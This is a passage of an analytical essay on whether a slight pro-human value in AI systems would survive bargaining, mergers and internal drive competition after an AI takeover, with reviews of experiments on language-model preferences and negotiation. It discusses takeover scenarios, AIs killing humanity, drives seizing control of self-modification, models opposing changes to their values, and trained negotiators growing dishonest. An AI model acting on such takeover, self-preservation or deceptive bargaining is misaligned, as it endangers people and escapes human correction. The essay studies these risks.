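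Critch's theorem doesn't force a faction to take that risk. A promise to spare humans whatever happens is also efficient, as long as the faction thinks every possible series of events could happen, because breaking the promise in any of them would leave the faction worse off. For the survival term to outlast even the worst run of 40 events, it would need about 94% of the weight at the start. This would be a small concession, because a term that covers only the survival of existing people takes a billionth of the resources however much weight it has. The faction should therefore ask for a very large weight on survival and make bets only with its more ambitious goals.

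The faction could also improve its beliefs before signing a deal. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch hoped that people who share control of powerful AI systems would exchange information to put themselves on more equal terms. His paper suggests that a party might give up some weight in return for what another party knows. This can be a good trade for a faction that would otherwise lose far more weight later through ignorance. But the other side has a reason to withhold what it knows if it expects to gain from the faction's mistakes, and Critch notes that parties may also misreport their beliefs.

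Filan asked whether rational agents should disagree for long. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that they can't if they started with the same beliefs and each knows what the other now believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch thinks both conditions are very far from true of people. Superintelligent AIs that could inspect each other's evidence might come closer to meeting them, and then the weights would hardly move. But these AIs might still start from different assumptions, especially if different companies had trained them.

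Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He told Filan that it could lead to many bad outcomes, and his main worry was that someone would simply use it. Everyone would be happy to sign up, and those with mistaken beliefs would then be badly hurt. He sees a conflict between cooperation and fairness, since the bets that persuade people to join also take power from the less informed. He compared this with the stock market, which gives the most resources to those who predict it best. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in a simple environment, but they did not test anything close to a merger between superintelligences.

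### When the strong no longer need the weak

Bets are only useful if the loser honors the result. Critch and Russell say that their approach could make negotiations more successful, but only if the parties still uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. They also point out that in real life an agent's creators usually continue to exist alongside it and might interfere.

This is especially bad for a weak faction. If the pro-human faction loses a bet, the others can easily take what it owes them, but if it wins, they may refuse to hand over what they owe. A series of bets that looks fair could therefore only reduce its share.

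A strong faction might reopen the deal even if nobody had made any bets. Suppose a pro-human faction has a bargaining power of a thousandth. When it signs the deal, the others would lose a tenth of everything without its agreement, so it gets all that humans need. Twenty years later, the others have built their own power stations and chip factories and would lose only a ten-millionth without the faction. If they can get out of the old deal and bargain again from scratch, humans get only a one-in-ten chance of survival, as in the earlier bargaining example.

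One of Arnold's readers asked anyone who hopes for a kind and all-powerful AI, "Once you permanently give away all your power, how do you guarantee any bargain?" The reader compared humans to a family dog. The family may love the dog but doesn't consult it about moving to the city, where all the good apartments may forbid pets.

A faction could protect itself by keeping control of something the others will always need, though that gets harder as their technology improves. It could also take its share immediately, for example by sending ships to the galaxies it wants before giving up its leverage. But people on Earth need protection for as long as they live there, so the faction can't collect all of that protection in advance.

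Reputation may help while there are several strong AIs. If they drop the weakest member of their coalition as soon as they can, the next weakest has reason to fear the same. The weaker members may therefore insist that everyone honour old deals, including ones with AIs that no longer matter. This protection weakens as power becomes more concentrated, and disappears once a single AI can defeat all the others together.

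In Dai's scheme, the original AIs hand everything over to a merged successor, so no strong party remains to seek new terms. The successor has no reason to reduce the pro-human weight, since that would lead to worse results by the standards it already has. This is true even if the weights shift with the evidence. Critch showed that such an agent acts as though it were uncertain which party has the right package of beliefs and values, and becomes more confident as it learns. It would want to keep learning, so it wouldn't try to freeze the weights halfway.

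The handover is dangerous for the pro-human faction, which has to check the merged AI while it still has the power to refuse. If it misses a flaw, it will have nothing left to bargain with when the flaw appears. The merged AI must also pass its objective on accurately to every copy it sends into space. If the copies vary and compete, selection against the pro-human term starts again.

Separate AIs could make verifiable commitments instead. The pro-human faction might inspect a rival's code and confirm that the rival will keep its promise. But an AI that can rewrite itself to make a promise may be able to remove it the same way. The faction would need to monitor every later version and successor, which it may not understand if the rival becomes much more intelligent.

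A safer commitment would rely on something outside either AI, such as a defence system around Earth that both had built and neither could switch off. Arnold doubts that any safeguard will work for long unless it is extremely powerful and wise, because he wants it to stop destructive AIs everywhere without stifling everything new and interesting. Protecting one planet takes far less wisdom, but the system would still need enough force to resist whatever the strongest AI later became. The other factions would have to agree to build it while they still needed the pro-human faction, since later they would have little to gain by constraining themselves.

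## Competing drives inside one AI

Drives inside one AI can't fight a war or separate, as different AIs can, and they may not bargain either. If they don't, how much a weak drive to spare humans affects what the AI does depends on how the AI combines its drives into a decision.

### Three ways to combine drives

If an AI has a single utility function in which human survival has a small coefficient, it follows the same weighted-sum rule as a merged AI. A tiny coefficient can be enough for the AI to save existing people, but a linear pro-human drive gets no stars when it competes with a stronger linear one. Because the AI maximizes a sum, there is no negotiation in which the weaker drive could get more by holding out for a better deal or by trading influence on one matter for influence on another.

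The drives might instead work like parties in a parliament, each with a share of the votes on every decision. A drive with a thousandth of the votes has a thousandth of the say however many galaxies are at stake, so its influence grows with the universe. Relative caring therefore suits a parliament, as even the reader who objected to Greenblatt's "slight caring" accepted, though he doubted that reinforcement learning would normally produce it.

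Or each drive might influence only some decisions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, helped develop this idea, called *shard theory*. In this theory, reinforcement strengthens whatever computations led to reward, so a trained system picks up many separate influences, or shards, each active in situations like the ones where it formed. This is also a reply to Greenblatt's reader, because an AI trained with a single number wouldn't necessarily end up maximising one.

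People often behave as if they had drives of this kind. In an online debate about Christiano's case for AI kindness, one participant noted that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal rights, but far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Someone who would stop to help an injured lamb may feel no concern for lambs when buying meat. Similarly, an AI might be devoted to people when talking to them, but still boil the oceans because its concern for people was inactive while it designed cooling systems.

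A context-dependent drive can also have more power than its overall size suggests. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks human drives usually have something like a veto over decisions that directly touch what they care about, such as when people refuse to put a price on something sacred. A pro-human drive that hardly ever affected the AI's behaviour could still save everyone if it had a veto over killing people and the AI recognised when a plan would kill them.

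### Trading votes for Earth

Philosophers designed the moral parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Under *proportional chances voting*, the rule Newberry and Ord favour, an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. Even a tiny minority might win, so the majority has a reason to offer it something.

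In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare and want pork pie, her favourite. Thirty care about pigs but not clams and want linguine with clams, ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and twenty only forbid pork. Most delegates would not choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

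The members of the parliament can also be drives within one AI instead of theories. Suppose a pro-human drive has one of 1,000 votes and a drive to build as much as possible has the rest. If they vote only on whether to spare Earth, humans have one chance in a thousand, and the pro-human drive has nothing else to bargain with.

Suppose instead that the drives decide together how to use all future resources. The pro-human drive wants to fill every galaxy with flourishing people, and without a deal it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding what happens to each galaxy. The building drive therefore expects to lose a thousandth of the universe. The pro-human drive can ask for Earth and offer to vote for building everywhere else in return. If sparing humans takes a billionth of all resources, the building drive gives up a million times less than it would have expected to lose without the deal,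 and humans are certain to survive.

The offer has value only because the pro-human drive would otherwise vote against building. A drive that wanted only the survival of existing people would have no use for distant galaxies. It could threaten to vote for leaving them empty unless it got Earth, but the building drive might refuse to give in. Even a mild, sincere wish for people to live in those galaxies would give the pro-human drive a better bargaining position.

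The trade also depends on the lottery being real. To prevent an option almost everyone rejects from winning by chance, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate as though a lottery would follow, but that the option with the most votes should then win. This works for imaginary delegates because a philosopher can stipulate that they never learn there is no lottery. Drives in a capable AI might learn this, and then the building drive would have no reason to bargain for a vote that could never change the result.

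In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show that bargaining over decisions together can give a much better result than bargaining over each separately. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between two moral theories. Under one, where the money goes matters most, and reducing extinction risk is the better use. Under the other, not killing matters most. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected score under both theories is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both together, she kills nobody and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories.

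Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a defect, since nobody can consider every future decision at once and the advice shouldn't depend on how someone divides decisions up. They tentatively prefer one version of the rival approach, which scores each option by adding up how good it is under each theory, weighted by the theory's probability. Their judgement is about how people should decide, and an AI's drives might work either way. But for the pro-human drive with one vote, considering Earth separately reduces humans' chance of survival from 100% to 0.1%.

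### Fallbacks for drives that can't leave

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the asymmetric Nash solution, with each theory's probability as its bargaining power. This solution requires a fallback, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear what "no agreement" means for moral theories in one person's head. They consider several fallbacks, and the choice among them matters a great deal for a weak drive.

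Suppose the pro-human drive has a thousandth of the bargaining power and its only goal is for existing people to survive, which requires a billionth of all resources.

| What happens without agreement | Humans' chance of survival under the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Each drive gets its worst result among the efficient deals | One in 1,000 |
| Each drive gets its worst result among all possible outcomes, including losing everything | Certain |
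| A lottery puts one drive in charge, and the pro-human drive would take only Earth | One in 1,000 |
| The same lottery, but the pro-human drive would take everything | Certain |
| The AI does nothing, and humans stay alive | Certain |

In the first row, the worst efficient deal for the building drive is the one that spares Earth, so that drive has only a billionth at stake. The pro-human drive can claim a thousandth of that billionth. In the second row, the building drive could lose everything, and giving up a billionth to avoid that is a small loss.

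Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see an advantage in the first kind of fallback, which is measured only among efficient deals. They imagine a grant-maker who receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines. Every theory the grant-maker takes seriously ranks some other proposal above it, so its arrival shouldn't affect which of the others gets the money. Measuring fallbacks only among efficient deals keeps such proposals from affecting the choice, but it also gives humans the worst odds in the table. A pro-human drive that valued the rest of the universe even slightly would escape this result, because an outcome in which it got everything would then count as efficient.

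*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory bargains with a share of the person's resources proportional to its probability. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) considers a similar way of splitting donations between charities, and notes that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If an AI gave its drives budgets like these, the pro-human drive would have a million times what it needed. It would still have to bargain, because use of the other 99.9% of the AI's resources could make Earth unlivable. But it could easily compensate the building drive for a delay.

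What an AI does when its drives are deadlocked is a matter of fact, whereas a philosopher can choose whichever fallback gives the most sensible advice. A fallback of doing nothing would protect humans well if the deadlock came before the AI had built much industry. If automated factories were already spreading across the planet, a deadlock might leave them running, and the pro-human drive would need enough influence to switch them off.

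### When the AI decides repeatedly

The same reader's worry about plans with many steps applies to any drive that wins only some of the time. If Earth needs the drive to win all of six independent decisions, and the drive has a 10% chance at each, Earth's overall chance is one in a million.

If the drive had to win only one of the six occasions, because it could then put people somewhere the AI would never disturb, it would have about a 47% chance of saving them. It seems more realistic that the drive would have to win every time, because an AI can dismantle a shelter later but can't undo an extinction. The best use of a single win would therefore be to constrain later decisions, for example by handing control of the shelters to a separate system. A parliament that makes one lasting deal has the same advantage over one that holds a new lottery every month.

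### Whether drives merge

Wentworth once argued that a parliament could last indefinitely if every member had a veto. He pointed out that such a parliament needn't act as though it had a single utility function, though many theorists think any system that doesn't waste resources must do so. It may refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one and also refuse the reverse swap, without anyone being able to exploit it. He suggested that human minds might contain parliaments like this.

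Wentworth later changed his mind after discussions with Soares. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with a co-author, argues that the committee's members would do better by signing a contract that turns them into a single utility maximiser. In its example, John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They share a pizza and get random offers to replace it, which both must accept. John blocks any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

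So John and David each agree to give up their veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. The members have a reason to sign another contract as long as any such gain is available. When none remains, the committee acts like an agent with one utility function.

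Settling on one utility function needn't be bad for a slight pro-human drive. The argument doesn't determine which function the drives end up with, and choosing one is an ordinary bargaining problem. A drive with a veto over killing people could insist that the function give their survival a high weight. But the contracts improve each drive's prospects only on average. A pro-human drive might accept a contract that settled humans' fate by an immediate random draw if it raised their chance of survival from 50% to 60%. In the other 40% of cases, nothing would then stop the AI from killing everyone.

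The pizza argument also assumes that whoever gives way now can be repaid later. One reader imagined John and David dying on a desert island when a boat arrives with room for only one of them. Neither will give up the place in return for a later favour. A pro-human drive is in the same position, because no later favour could make up for the deaths of the people it cares about.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the committee wastes opportunities only because its members don't look ahead. If they can see that accepting anchovy now will let them get pepperoni next, they can make both trades without completing their preferences. Otherwise, they don't know they are missing anything and have no reason to sign a contract. Someone replied that Thornley's rule might fill in a missing preference with each choice, so the committee would still become a single maximiser, only more slowly.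 Wentworth and his co-author call their argument an intuitive sketch and note that it assumes the members expect the same offers. They add that a designer or a training process might complete an AI's preferences even if the AI never thought of doing so.

### What reflection does to the weaker drives

Turner expects drives to reach an agreement once an AI can reflect on them. He described how this might work in an AI trained to value diamonds. The AI notices that some of its possible future selves would care less about diamonds, and it avoids becoming them because that would lead to fewer diamonds. Its drives eventually agree on a lasting set of values, in an internal version of the value handshake.

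Soares responded in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that an AI which knows it has shards needn't conclude that it should maximise diamonds, because only some of its shards concern diamonds. The shard that feels strongest also may not survive. Someone may strongly enjoy mocking opponents and feel only faint unease about it, but after they think it over, the unease might outweigh the enjoyment. Turner replied that Soares had overlooked the parts of his account about preventing drift and reaching the handshake, though he agreed that the process seemed sensitive in some ways.

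Soares's objection is weaker against a small pro-human drive. He stressed that building an AI that maximises diamonds is a different problem from building one that makes a little diamond. Human survival only requires solving the second kind of problem, so the pro-human shard could concede most of what it bargains for and still save people. But it must keep some influence until the shards reach an agreement. One of Turner's readers worried that if training continued to reward seeking power, the power-seeking shard would keep growing while the others tried to stop it.

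Another of Greenblatt's readers thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI would end up effectively maximising whichever motive was strongest. He argued that an AI has an incentive to make its goals stable, and that one motive winning outright might be more stable than several sharing power. Greenblatt answered that his hopes didn't depend on an AI having a humanlike mix of motives, and he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the relevant way at roughly 50%. Stability alone doesn't seem to favour a single winner, since a weighted sum of several goals can be just as stable. The more serious danger is that the strongest drive gains enough control over the AI's self-modification to remove the others.

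In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason why weak drives might last. He assumes that goals try to preserve themselves, and that they bargain with the AI's wish to make its goals more systematic. External rewards affect each goal's bargaining position but don't fully determine the result. Even a "dumb" drive could then keep significant influence as other drives became much more intelligent, because it had locked in that influence earlier. Ngo compares this to the hold that childhood goals can have on an adult. A pro-human drive that formed early in training might therefore outlast many stronger drives that formed later.

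For this to happen, drives need some awareness of their situation. Ngo finds that plausible for drives as broad as a whole worldview but less so for narrower ones. A critic argued that a coalition of drives is unstable because its members could choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that this would waste most of what they could gain by cooperating. He said that countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but other countries tend to overtake them. That comparison may not help humans much, because a dictatorship inside an AI that had already taken over the world would have no rivals to overtake it.

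### When every drive gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when several agents can form one larger agent that all of them prefer to acting alone. They represent each agent as a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to outcomes the agent favours. They define an agent's welfare as the average logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, because language models are usually trained to maximise the log-probability of text.

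Lee and colleagues compare two ways of combining agents. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, which is like picking a dictator by lottery. They prove that this can never make some agents better off without making another worse off. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each agent's probabilities to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This can make every agent better off, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

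Two drives with equal weights show how it works:

| Outcome | Building drive | Pro-human drive | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expands and shelters people | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| AI expands and people die | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| AI protects people and never expands | 1% | 9% | 3% |

Each drive has a welfare of about −0.36 when acting alone and about −0.32 in the combined agent. Both gain because their disagreements partly cancel out and the outcome that both like best becomes more likely. If the only options were to spare humans or not, they couldn't both gain. The combined probability would lie between the two drives' own probabilities, so at least one drive would get less of what it favoured.

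The gain disappears for a weak drive. With a thousandth of the weight, the pro-human drive hardly changes the building drive's probabilities, and its welfare falls to about −0.53. Lee and colleagues would say the pro-human drive did better alone, but it can't act alone when it shares an AI with other drives, so this comparison doesn't show that it would leave or resist. An agent's probabilities also may not measure what it wants, because an AI could expect human extinction without favouring it.

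In the theory, however, some groups of agents have no choice of positive weights that makes everyone better off. In its account of language models, bringing out a benevolent persona also brings out an antagonistic counterpart, so strengthening a small pro-human drive could also strengthen a hostile one.

### Taking niceness apart

A pro-human drive could keep all its influence while the AI changed what the drive was for. One participant in the debate over Christiano's argument pointed out that niceness and the idea of a human are both made up of simpler concepts. A reflective AI could take both ideas apart and build new ones that still satisfied whatever part of it responded to niceness, but fitted better with its other values. The result might be worthless to people. For instance, the AI might decide that a person is a momentary mental state, and fill space with copies of people's minds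 frozen in a moment of bliss.

Bargaining would add to this pressure. Even if the building drive can't outvote the pro-human drive, it gains from any new concept of "human" that takes fewer resources to satisfy, so it has a reason to favour that concept whenever the AI reconsiders its values.

The same participant doubted that an AI would learn to care for people the way good friends do. People became good at caring over thousands of years, partly because the people being cared for could complain and force changes. A medieval person with godlike powers would probably have made their loved ones miserable. AI training involves much less of this correction from the people being cared for.

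Turner's reply about diamonds also applies here. A drive has a reason to resist changes to its own concept, because an AI with the new concept would produce less of what the drive currently favours. That defence works only if the AI foresees the effect of the change and the drive has enough influence to block it. One commenter was nervous about relying on this defence, since it might be the only thing preventing an AI's concepts from becoming more and more alien.

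Others in the debate shared Christiano's hope that learning from people and being rewarded for kindness would give AIs a better starting point than this argument suggests. The commenter who argued this most fully didn't think it guaranteed a good outcome, because nobody knows what a mind with many goals would end up wanting after long reflection, and humans don't live long enough to find out.

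## What experiments on present AI systems show

Researchers can test parts of the theory on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can't take over the world, but they express preferences, discuss moral questions in groups and bargain with each other. For example, researchers can check whether a single utility function fits a model's choices, and whether a weaker bargainer gets less.

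### One model's preferences

The weighted-sum rule applies to a single AI only if something like a utility function describes its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model to choose which of two it would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer, and then looked for scores for the events that would predict the answers.

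Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones preferred event A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. These results fit an AI with one ranking of outcomes, but an AI whose drives had already reached a bargain might answer just as consistently.

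Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between lives. They asked models about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a logarithmic curve to the scores. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

If a powerful AI valued human survival on the same logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of survivors would add the same value. Taking a single survivor as the zero point, saving eight million people would secure about 70% of the value of saving all eight billion, so the AI could mostly satisfy its pro-human value by keeping a small fraction of humanity alive. But nobody knows whether the curve would hold for such large numbers.

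The results on patience are more encouraging. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, so it was impatient about short delays but much less so about long ones. On a standard hyperbolic curve, a one-month delay to a prize a million years away lowers its value by less than a ten-millionth, however impatient the AI is about next month. With a constant discount rate of 5% a year, the same delay would lower the prize's value by 0.4%. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, but the researchers excluded models with inconsistent answers, and preferences about money may not extend to galaxies.

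A critic who reran part of the experiment doubted that the models had interpreted the questions about lives as intended. A model asked whether it preferred that one group or another "are saved" might have compared the two as pieces of news, without assuming that the other group would die. When the critic reworded the options to make the deaths explicit, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when the question added that "you" meant an AI assistant, so the apparent selfishness may come partly from the model not treating "you" as an AI.

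The study's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world and needn't produce the same numbers. The author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. No single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various items, although these estimates concerned the person's preferences and not the model's own.

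Exchange rates inferred from a model's answers to short questions are a poor measure of how much weight it gives to a pro-human value. Rewording the questions changed the rates by a factor of about four, and nobody has shown that the rates would stay the same if the model had real resources to divide.

Other experiments test which values models prioritise when values conflict. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) raises the possibility that models' advice on everyday dilemmas favours exploration and autonomy over care and connection. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), people and models could swap their bundle of goods for someone else's. A substantial fraction of the people made selfless swaps, but most of the models never did. This experiment comes close to testing kindness in Christiano's sense, but models have no use for the goods, so they may have treated the task as a game to win.

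### Preferences that don't affect behaviour

A model might rank human survival highly and still do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They first measured each model's preferences much as Mazeika and colleagues had, and again found consistent rankings. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people from a certain country.

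Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do well, instead of leaving this out | 76.8% |
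| Winning funds something harmful, instead of nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than in a competition with nothing at stake. They could do better work when urged to, so they weren't already at their limit.

The harmful causes did affect the work. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before comparing the entries. A trained aversion to harm seems to have influenced the models, even though their own rankings had no such effect. This looks a little like a drive that is active only in certain situations, though the experiment can't distinguish a drive from a learned habit.

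Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they measured only the quality of written work. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

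Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared language models' results on standard preference tests with their behaviour in three games. Players choose how much to pay into a shared fund in the first game, must together contribute enough to avert a disaster in the second, and draw on a common resource in the third. The researchers gave the models 24 descriptions of what to care about, covering their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

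Preferences measured by 15 standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. Watching what an AI does when caring about people conflicts with its other goals therefore seems a better way to find out whether it cares than asking it. No player represents the environment in these games, and humans might likewise have no representative in a bargain between AIs. But the players decide how much to contribute or take, and don't negotiate over what the environment gets.

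### Groups of models

AIs that each reject harming people when alone might accept it after a discussion. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* with six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7, both alone and in six-round discussions with one or two copies of itself. The researchers ran each trial three times.

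Groups of models were more willing than single models to approve of direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds of a higher approval rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that would kill one person and save several. All six models shifted towards accepting harm, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

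The shift is clearer than its explanation. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups put more weight overall on helping everyone equally, but most of their estimates for individual models show a decrease. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results, and concern for the greater good can't explain that.

The groups may have accepted more harm without caring less about humans, since the five people saved are human too. An AI whose pro-human value counts survivors would accept the same trade. The result is more worrying if the value gives each person a right to refuse, because AIs might talk each other out of respecting that right.

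Every group in this experiment consisted of copies of one model, so it can't show whether a value loses influence when only one member holds it. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, came closer to testing this by mixing six different models, most of them small. Each model rated 90 moral statements alone, with five copies of itself, and with the five other models. After four rounds of discussion, most groups had agreed on a single answer. The models' separate answers did not reliably predict the group's answer, and groups often moved towards one end of the scale. But they did not report a general shift towards accepting harm.

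The researchers used another language model to classify the reasons the agents gave for agreeing. It attributed about 63% of the relevant responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to peer pressure, but only 0.2% of those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In a separate setup, a supervisor relayed the agents' views to each other. When the researchers told the supervisor to talk agents out of their first answers, the share attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%.

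A pro-human AI that gives in to its peers may do less for humans than one whose values get a tiny weight in a merger, because a lone dissenter that adopts the majority's answer adds nothing to the result. However, the instructions chosen for *MAEBE* usually led to agreement, and the experiment didn't give one agent a distinct value and track it. It therefore shows how easily models conform, but leaves open whether a real minority value would disappear.

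The wording of moral questions also matters in groups. *MAEBE* presents models with a statement in favor of causing extreme pain in an experiment that is certain to produce a painkiller for millions, and a reversed version in favor of letting the millions suffer instead. An agent with a settled view should accept one and reject the other, but most models changed their position substantially, sometimes moving to the opposite side of neutral. GPT-4o is similarly sensitive to wording in trolley problems. It gives the utilitarian answer 99% of the time when asked whether an act is "morally permissible" instead of whether "I" should do it.

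### Bargaining between unequal agents

In bargaining theory, a party gets better terms if it has a good alternative to a deal and little time pressure. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes price negotiations in which some models had both advantages and others had poor alternatives and a lot of time pressure. Most ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position opened with extremely high prices, and buyers in a strong position opened with extremely low ones. The models then conceded more when they were strong and less when they were weak. Only GPT-4.1-nano held out more firmly when it had the advantage.

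A weak pro-human AI would do surprisingly well against opponents like the AI systems in these experiments, because they wouldn't use their stronger bargaining position. But a superintelligence would probably notice its advantage.

Being more capable already helps AI systems bargain. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did better than weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, though some roles also carried an advantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how models bargain over supply contracts with how ideally rational traders would. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

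Fairly recent models can still accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over a single item. Sonnet sometimes tried to accept a losing offer even though it had information on what the item was worth to it, or what it would cost to supply. In one negotiation a safeguard blocked the trade, and both sides got nothing. The bargaining formulas assume that nobody accepts less than they would get without a deal. If a pro-human AI could make this mistake, it might sign away resources people needed to survive, and no safeguard would block the deal.

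The formulas also assume that each side's values affect the deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated over several issues at once. They could work out what the other side wanted, but didn't reliably use this to get more of what they themselves valued most. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on each side's priorities. Requiring agents to say what they wanted in return for a concession made individual offers look more strategic but didn't make the final deals more efficient. A pro-human AI that bargained like this might ask for far too much, or trade away the one thing it cared about.

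Training can make models tougher negotiators without producing better deals overall. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining between buyers and sellers with different information. Before training, the side that knew less benefited from its ignorance, contrary to theory. Rewarding models for good bargains made them stronger negotiators but less honest. When both sides trained together, they became aggressive, sellers came out ahead, and the total benefit from trade fell below that of the untrained agents. AIs that learned to negotiate this way might bluff about how little they would lose without a deal.

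All these experiments study unequal bargaining between two sides, so they can't show whether several strong AIs would form a coalition and leave a weak one out. The stakes are only points or imaginary money, and nobody outside the talks gets hurt.

### Why answers to a prompt are weak evidence

If a language model says it would give up a billionth of the galaxies to keep humanity alive, that is weak evidence that it would do so. Developers train chatbots to give considerate answers, so a model that cared about humans and one that had only learned what to say would probably answer alike. The answer also requires no sacrifice, since a model choosing between "A" and "B" doesn't have to slow down factories it has already built or risk losing ground to a rival.

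Even if an AI's answer were sincere, it would show only that the AI's pro-human value had a weight above about a billionth. The AI could still have a stronger wish that conflicted with human survival, choose differently partway through a long project, or have an idea of "humanity" that no human would accept.

No experiment on present models can reproduce the situation of an AI that had taken over the world, which people could no longer correct, retrain or switch off. Such an AI might also have rewritten itself many times by then. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their strongest preferences, which gives some support to Ngo's assumption that goals try to preserve themselves. But this too was a stated preference, and the researchers don't claim that present models actively resist changes to their values.

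Alarming answers are weak evidence for the same reasons. GPT-4o's exchange rates don't show that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person. Behaviour is stronger evidence, especially if a model gives up something it was working towards, does so in several different situations, and doesn't know that anyone is testing it.

### A missing experiment

None of these studies gives one negotiator a slight concern for people outside the talks and measures whether that concern survives the bargaining. There may be no published experiment that does, though one would be fairly easy to run with existing models.

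Researchers could have five AI agents negotiate over 1,000 hours of computing time. Each agent would earn points for hours spent on its own project, and one would also earn a few points if the group spent a single hour running a flood warning system for a village. The villagers would take no part in the talks. If the agents built a successor to maximise a weighted sum of their scores, it should run the warning system whenever the village's weight was above about a thousandth. Researchers could test weights above and below that threshold to see whether the agents' deals change there.

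Researchers could test other mechanisms by changing the rules. If all five agents had to agree, the one that cared about the village would have a veto, whereas a majority rule would let the others exclude it. Researchers could also give the concern to the most or least capable model, or give a weak form of it to all five. They could let a rival threaten to switch off the warning system, or make the concern linear by adding villages, each needing another hour, until protecting them all took most of the computing time.

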